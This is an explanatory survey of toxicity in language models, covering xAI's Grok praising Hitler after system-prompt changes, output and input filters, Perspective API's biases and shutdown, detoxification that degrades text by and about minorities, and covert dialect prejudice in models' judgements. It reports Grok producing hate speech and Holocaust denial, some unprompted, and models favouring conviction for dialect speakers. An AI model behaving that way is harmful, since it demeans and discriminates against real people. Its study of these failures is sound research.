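A well-known recent failure of a deployed chatbot began with a change to its instructions. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Burke (2025) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that it also blamed people with Jewish surnames for extreme anti-white activism. Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting from users.

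Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update on the night of July 7 added outdated lines to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. The lines were live for 16 hours. xAI identified the ones responsible by removing instructions and running tests. These lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its core values and reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

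This account comes from xAI itself, but it fits the research. InstructGPT became much more toxic when instructed to be toxic, and base models closely match the tone of a prompt. Although Grok wasn't told to be hateful, it was told to match its context, some of which was hateful.

xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, and called the episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Neither point is very reassuring. A model whose alignment gives way to a few lines of instruction was fragile beforehand, and there were other incidents. In May 2025, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the system prompt, as Michigan Public recounted in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started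 calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

The OECD incident entry *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League ranked Grok last of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content. In March, Reuters cited a Sky News report that X was investigating further racist and offensive posts Grok had written in response to users, but couldn't verify the video behind that report (*X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot*, 2026).

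### What filters add

During the July episode, xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. That describes an output filter, a classifier that checks a reply before anyone sees it. Some score the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. An input filter checks the user's request instead.

An output filter has an advantage over alignment because it checks the finished text, so it can catch a toxic reply whether the cause was a high temperature, a bad system prompt or damaging fine-tuning. An input filter would have been less help with the posts that Grok made without provocation.

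Howard and colleagues tested three classifiers as input filters, using them to decide which prompts should get a greedy reply instead of one sampled at high temperature. One of them, Shieldstral, preserved 93% to nearly 100% of refusals at T = 2, about as many as refusal-gated decoding. But on a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts, it also diverted to greedy decoding 40% to 53% of the prompts that the models had answered. Qwen2.5 had refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests in that set, so most of the answered prompts diverted for that model must have been harmless. LlamaGuard-4 diverted far fewer, 6% to 14%, but preserved fewer refusals. False alarms in this experiment only made the text somewhat less varied, but in a product that blocks flagged requests, they would leave users without an answer.

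An output filter's false alarms matter more as the model improves. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are toxic, and the filter catches 90% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of clean replies. The filter cuts the toxic share that reaches users to about 0.2%, and roughly a third of the replies it blocks are clean. If alignment has already reduced the toxic share to 0.1%, more than 90% of the blocked replies are clean. This calculation assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. If the same people labelled the data for both, both may miss the same kinds of abuse.

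A separate classifier also needs its own computing power. In Howard and colleagues' tests, LlamaGuard-4 increased the median response time by 4.5% to 18.7%, and the smaller Shieldstral increased it by 1.1% to 3.1%. Both needed a second graphics processor. Like decoding-time detoxification, this kind of filter works only where the operator controls the software.

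## Does a low toxicity score mean the text is harmless?

A text with a low toxicity score can still be harmful. The score predicts how people would label a short text, and it depends heavily on individual words. Scores match human judgement closely enough to show large differences between models. They are much less reliable for models that developers have already detoxified, for text by or about minority groups, and for comparisons between studies. A model can also treat people unfairly without producing text that a toxicity classifier would flag.

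### How a classifier learns its scores

Developers ask several people to label each of many comments as toxic or not, then train a classifier to predict the labels. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one in a common way. If y is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic and s is the classifier's score, the training penalty is

−y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

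For a group of comments that the classifier can't tell apart, the penalty is lowest when s equals the group's average label. Suppose annotators called 40% of the training comments containing the word "gay" toxic, because many of them were attacks on gay people. A classifier that looked only at this word would score all of them 0.4, including the harmless ones. Real classifiers use more context, but they need enough harmless examples to learn the difference. Hartmann and colleagues report that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests of Perspective API.

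Toxicity classifiers can also make the opposite error and give a low score to abuse that contains no familiar rude word. *Toxic Bias*, a study of how Perspective API scores German text, describes earlier research in which well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered a message's score. Classifiers also handle some languages less well than others. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

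Perspective API's published definition of toxicity covers comments that are both rude and likely to make people leave, but its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The tool scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It scores only the first 501 characters, roughly 120 tokens of English, so it may have missed the later part of the 200-token continuations in Xu, He and colleagues' tests of sampling settings.

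Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did this on a set in which half the texts were toxic. If the calibration is right for that set, and a share π of the texts in some other collection is toxic, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text with score s is toxic:

πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − s))

In a collection where 4% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.5 then means a 4% chance of toxicity, and a score of 0.9 means 27%. The ranking of texts stays the same, but a score above the usual cutoff of 0.5 no longer means that a text is more likely toxic than not.

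### Agreement with people

*RealToxicityPrompts* compared toxicity scores with the judgements of three of its authors on 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. The correlation was 0.83 for the web documents but only 0.65 for GPT-2's texts. Squaring these figures shows that the scores accounted for about 69% of the variation in the judgements for the web documents and 42% for GPT-2's texts. With 100 texts in each group, sampling error could put the GPT-2 correlation anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.75, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

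One likely cause is that the classifier learned from readers' comments, which differ from a model's output. Another is the standard test's limit of 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues point out that this limit leaves little context for a judgement and can cut a word in half, leaving letters that spell a rude one. Agreement with human raters tended to improve with longer continuations.

### What happens after strong detoxification

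Welbl and colleagues carried out the most thorough early check of detoxification against human judgement. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and tried three countermeasures:

- Filtering the training text. They removed documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective API, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the collection.
- Filtering the output. The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping when a separate classifier scored one below 0.01. If none passed, the software returned the lowest-scoring one.
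- PPLM, the method that steers a model's hidden states with gradients.

| Countermeasure | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
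| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The team then had 49 annotators rate 300 continuations for each version compared, with at least three people rating each text. The team deliberately included many high-scoring texts and weighted the results to correct for this. Average human ratings were broadly in line with the automatic scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity.

The high scores that remained after detoxification were much less reliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than expected from the scores. The gap widened with stronger detoxification, and after the strongest measures most of these texts were false alarms. In the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

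Part of the reason is that false alarms make up a larger share of flagged text as a model improves. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless continuations, even a model that never writes anything toxic would have a toxicity probability of about 2.5%.

Some published results are well below that. At its strongest setting, reward-augmented decoding (RAD) reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability to 0.001. A model that never wrote anything toxic would score that low only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 25,000 of its continuations. Perspective API is probably not that accurate on ordinary text, so RAD may also have stopped the model from writing harmless text that the classifier would flag.

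### The cost to minority groups

Welbl and colleagues looked for this kind of damage by measuring loss, the training penalty of −log p averaged over the tokens of existing text (higher is worse). The strictest training filter raised the loss to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third the size. People still found the filtered models' writing almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as the unfiltered model's, so checking only general writing quality would not have revealed the damage.

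Filtering also harmed predictions about some groups more than others. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for sentences about women. The unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group tested, yet filtering harmed its predictions for that group most.

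Dialect had a similar effect. African-American English is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, and it makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4. Filtering raised the loss more on tweets in this dialect than on tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white users. When the team used the tweets as prompts, the automatic scores and the human ratings gave different pictures:

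| Measure | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, unfiltered model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability, strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Mean human rating, unfiltered model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mean human rating, strictest training filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

People found about the same toxicity after both kinds of prompt. They rated only 100 texts for each kind, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a modest difference is still possible. But their ratings don't support the large gap in the automatic scores.

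A small change in loss doesn't prove that a method is fair, either. Suppose an output filter accepts each text about women with a probability of only 1%. The filtered model's probability for such a text is its original probability times 0.01, divided by the overall acceptance rate. Since that rate is at most 1, the loss per token rises by at most −log(0.01)/n for a text of n tokens. For 100 tokens, that is only 0.046, even though the filter blocks about 99% of texts about women.

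Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same bias in decoding-time methods. They applied PPLM, GeDi, output filtering and further training on non-toxic text to GPT-2 medium, then measured its perplexity on tweets that Perspective API had scored as non-toxic. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English but by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

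Stronger detoxification made the bias worse. Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and strong GeDi settings raised that ratio to almost 400. Perplexity rises sharply when a method pushes even a few ordinary words close to zero probability, so this increase doesn't mean the text became hundreds of times worse.

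Human ratings are a better guide to how much readers would notice. The models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each variety, and crowdworkers compared the results with the original GPT-2's continuations. Every method reduced toxicity, but the detoxified models' continuations were consistently worse after prompts in African-American English and tended to change the subject.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the bias to two faults in the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in toxic text. A classifier learns both correlations, and detoxification passes them on to the model. Perplexity also rises partly because the methods were trained on news comments but tested on tweets. That mismatch affects both varieties, so it doesn't readily explain the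 gap between them.

The practical harm is that some users have to change how they write to get good answers, or find that a system avoids talking about them. The team's example is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Prejudice without rude words

A model can also judge people by their dialect without insulting them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for this by giving 12 models the same kind of prompt with a text in either African-American or standard American English. In one setting, the two texts had the same meaning. The researchers then compared the probabilities of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as descriptions of the speaker. For a word w, the association with the dialect is the average over pairs of

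log [ p(w | dialect version) / p(w | standard version) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the dialect version and 0.001 after the standard one, that pair contributes ln(0.002/0.001) ≈ 0.69, even though the prompt contains no mention of race.

The models associated African American English with more negative traits than Americans had attributed to African Americans in any survey since 1933. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models favoured conviction 68.7% of the time when the statement was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. A toxicity score would not detect any of this, because a word like "convicted" is not toxic.

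Training on human feedback seems to have changed the models' associations with race only when a prompt named it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words most associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had this training. For speakers of African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. The two models may differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison alone what the training did.

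In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test by training Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Associations with named racial groups shifted more than associations with the dialect, which kept the same overall pattern. Llama 3 linked the dialect with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. The team updated only a small set of added weights, so fuller training might change more.

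Later studies find the problem in newer models and other dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had models rate paired tweets on 12 traits and found more bias when both versions appeared together, as could happen when a model ranks job applicants. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in increased the bias further. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they named a race rather than a dialect, and alignment may have trained models to avoid bias only when race is named. Training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same rating reduced the bias for some traits, though less reliably in side-by-side comparisons.

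Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, tested ten open models on words that a landlord, neighbour or flatmate might use. All ten linked African-American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than they did standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard when the models judged a tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer. This suggests that a dialect's prestige matters as well as its speakers' race. Two native speakers checked the Nigerian sentences, but a language model wrote them, so they may not fully match how Nigerians write.

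Preference-based fine-tuning could add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often ranked texts in African-American English lower, with accuracy about 4% worse on average. A language model trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to avoid the dialect.

### What the end of Perspective API does to comparisons

Perspective API scores from different years are hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the API without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored old texts with a newer version. About 10,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of the 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, also changed,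 although their outputs were the same.

Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.48 for GPT-2 Small on non-toxic prompts in 2020, while Deng and Raffel measured 0.257 for GPT-2 Large in 2023. A newer version of the scorer may partly explain the difference. If so, a reader who compared a new method's score with the 2020 figure could credit the method with an improvement that came from the scorer.

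Until now, researchers could compare old and new outputs by scoring both with the same version of Perspective API, but this will be impossible after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because there is less demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to compare a replacement with Perspective API on those texts, but not to score the output of a new model.

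The obvious replacements for Perspective API have similar faults. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw published, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while its name stays the same, as Perspective API did. Some newer classifiers let users define harmful text, so two studies can easily use different definitions. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions.

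The closure of Perspective API could at least end a circular practice. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers and found researchers using it to filter training text, label data and grade the resulting models. If Perspective API wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, filtering removes the dialect from the training text and the model writes less of it. The model then gets a better score from Perspective API, which hides the error. Welbl and colleagues' training filter had this weakness, but their output filter used a different classifier, and their human ratings provided an independent check.

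### Benchmarks that disagree

The choice of task can change the result as much as the choice of model. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran five older chat models on four safety benchmarks, including 1,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts. They then asked the models to summarise each prompt instead of responding to it. On the toxic prompts, the share of outputs that Perspective API flagged rose from 3.2% to 18.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 5.9% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B, but fell from 5.9% to 3.6% for Llama 2 7B.

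The team sees a gap in existing tests, but a higher score for a summary isn't always a failure. The models' instructions were to capture the core intent without leaving anything out, and an accurate summary of an abusive text may have to convey the abuse. On HarmBench, which tests whether models carry out harmful requests, summarising reduced Mistral's share of harmful outputs from 89% to 13%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts in the language of finance, sports, social media and chemical engineering while keeping their harmful intent. Perspective API flagged fewer outputs in all four styles. The researchers conclude that technical vocabulary hides toxicity from the classifier. But the models may also have responded more politely to more formal prompts, and nobody read the outputs to check.

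Finally, they ran all four benchmarks' classifiers on the same outputs and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Most pairs of classifiers scored below 0.20. Some of this disagreement is expected, because one classifier looks for refusals and another for successful attacks. The disagreement between Perspective API and a hate speech classifier is more worrying, because they measure similar things. Their kappa was 0.33 on Gehman and colleagues' prompts and only 0.08 on ToxiGen, where most of the toxicity is implicit.

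### Which earlier results still stand

The formulas for ordinary decoding rules show that they don't take toxicity into account, so that argument doesn't depend on any classifier. Large differences within one experiment are also fairly reliable if the team used the same prompts, scorer and time period for every version. For example, scorer errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between GPT-2 trained further on toxic web text and GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text. The large reductions that Li and colleagues found after DPO are similarly convincing evidence of a real drop. The evidence is stronger still where people confirmed the scores, as they did for InstructGPT and in Welbl and colleagues' study.

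Toxicity scores are much less reliable for ranking detoxification methods that score close together, particularly when one method was trained on labels related to the test or used the test's own score to decide when to stop. Near-zero scores are weak evidence of near-zero toxicity. Comparisons between papers, dialects and languages are also weaker, so Li and colleagues' results are better evidence that toxicity fell in Hindi than that Hindi output was more or less toxic than English output. The tests of whether models keep refusing harmful requests mostly used other judges, which have their own errors.

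### One standard or many?

Even a perfect classifier's score depends on whose opinion it predicts. Suppose a comment attacks a group that makes up a quarter of the annotators. Nine in ten of them call it toxic, but only one in ten of the others do. The average is 0.30, so the usual cutoff labels the comment harmless. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreement reflects people's identities and experience and is not just noise. RLHF and DPO usually merge these conflicting judgments into a single training signal, which gives minority views too little weight.

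One argument for a common standard is that toxic text often hurts people other than the user. Someone who enjoys racist jokes would choose a permissive setting, and the jokes could still reach other people. A common standard is also easier to test and to hold a company to. Welbl and colleagues also think a language model generally shouldn't use slurs that some groups have reclaimed, because members of those groups may use the words safely but a model has no identity. They accept that some applications are exceptions.

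Diaconescu and colleagues tested whether software could adapt to individuals without retraining the model. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and estimated each person's sensitivity to six kinds of toxic language:

sensitivity = Σ (d × t) / Σ d, where d = 1 − rating/100

Here, t is a reply's Perspective API score for that kind of language, and the sums run over the replies that the person rated. The team then compared seven methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some changed the prompt, some steered the model during decoding, and others chose among finished replies. The error was the average gap between the scores of the model's reply and those of the reply the person liked best.

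All seven methods reduced the error, by 28% to 47%. The best one added safety instructions and examples to the prompt, but it mostly made the text safer for everyone instead of adapting to each person. It also had the lowest score on a test of general knowledge. Some of the methods that steered decoding or selected replies matched individual profiles better but reduced the overall error less. Results also varied between groups, and rewriting the prompt increased the error for mixed-race users.

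The sensitivity formula is a weak point. Suppose Ana sees replies that score 0.6 and 0, and rates them 0 and 100. Her sensitivity is 0.6. Ben sees the same replies, has no preference and rates both 50, yet his sensitivity is 0.3. Carla sees replies that score 0.1 and 0, and rates them 0 and 100 as Ana did, but her sensitivity is only 0.1 because she saw milder text. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles may partly reflect the replies people happened to see and the classifier's biases. Both the profiles and the test use Perspective API, so the experiment shows that software can move a model's scores towards a personal target, but not that users would find the replies less offensive. The team recommends personal settings only within broader safety limits that apply to everyone.
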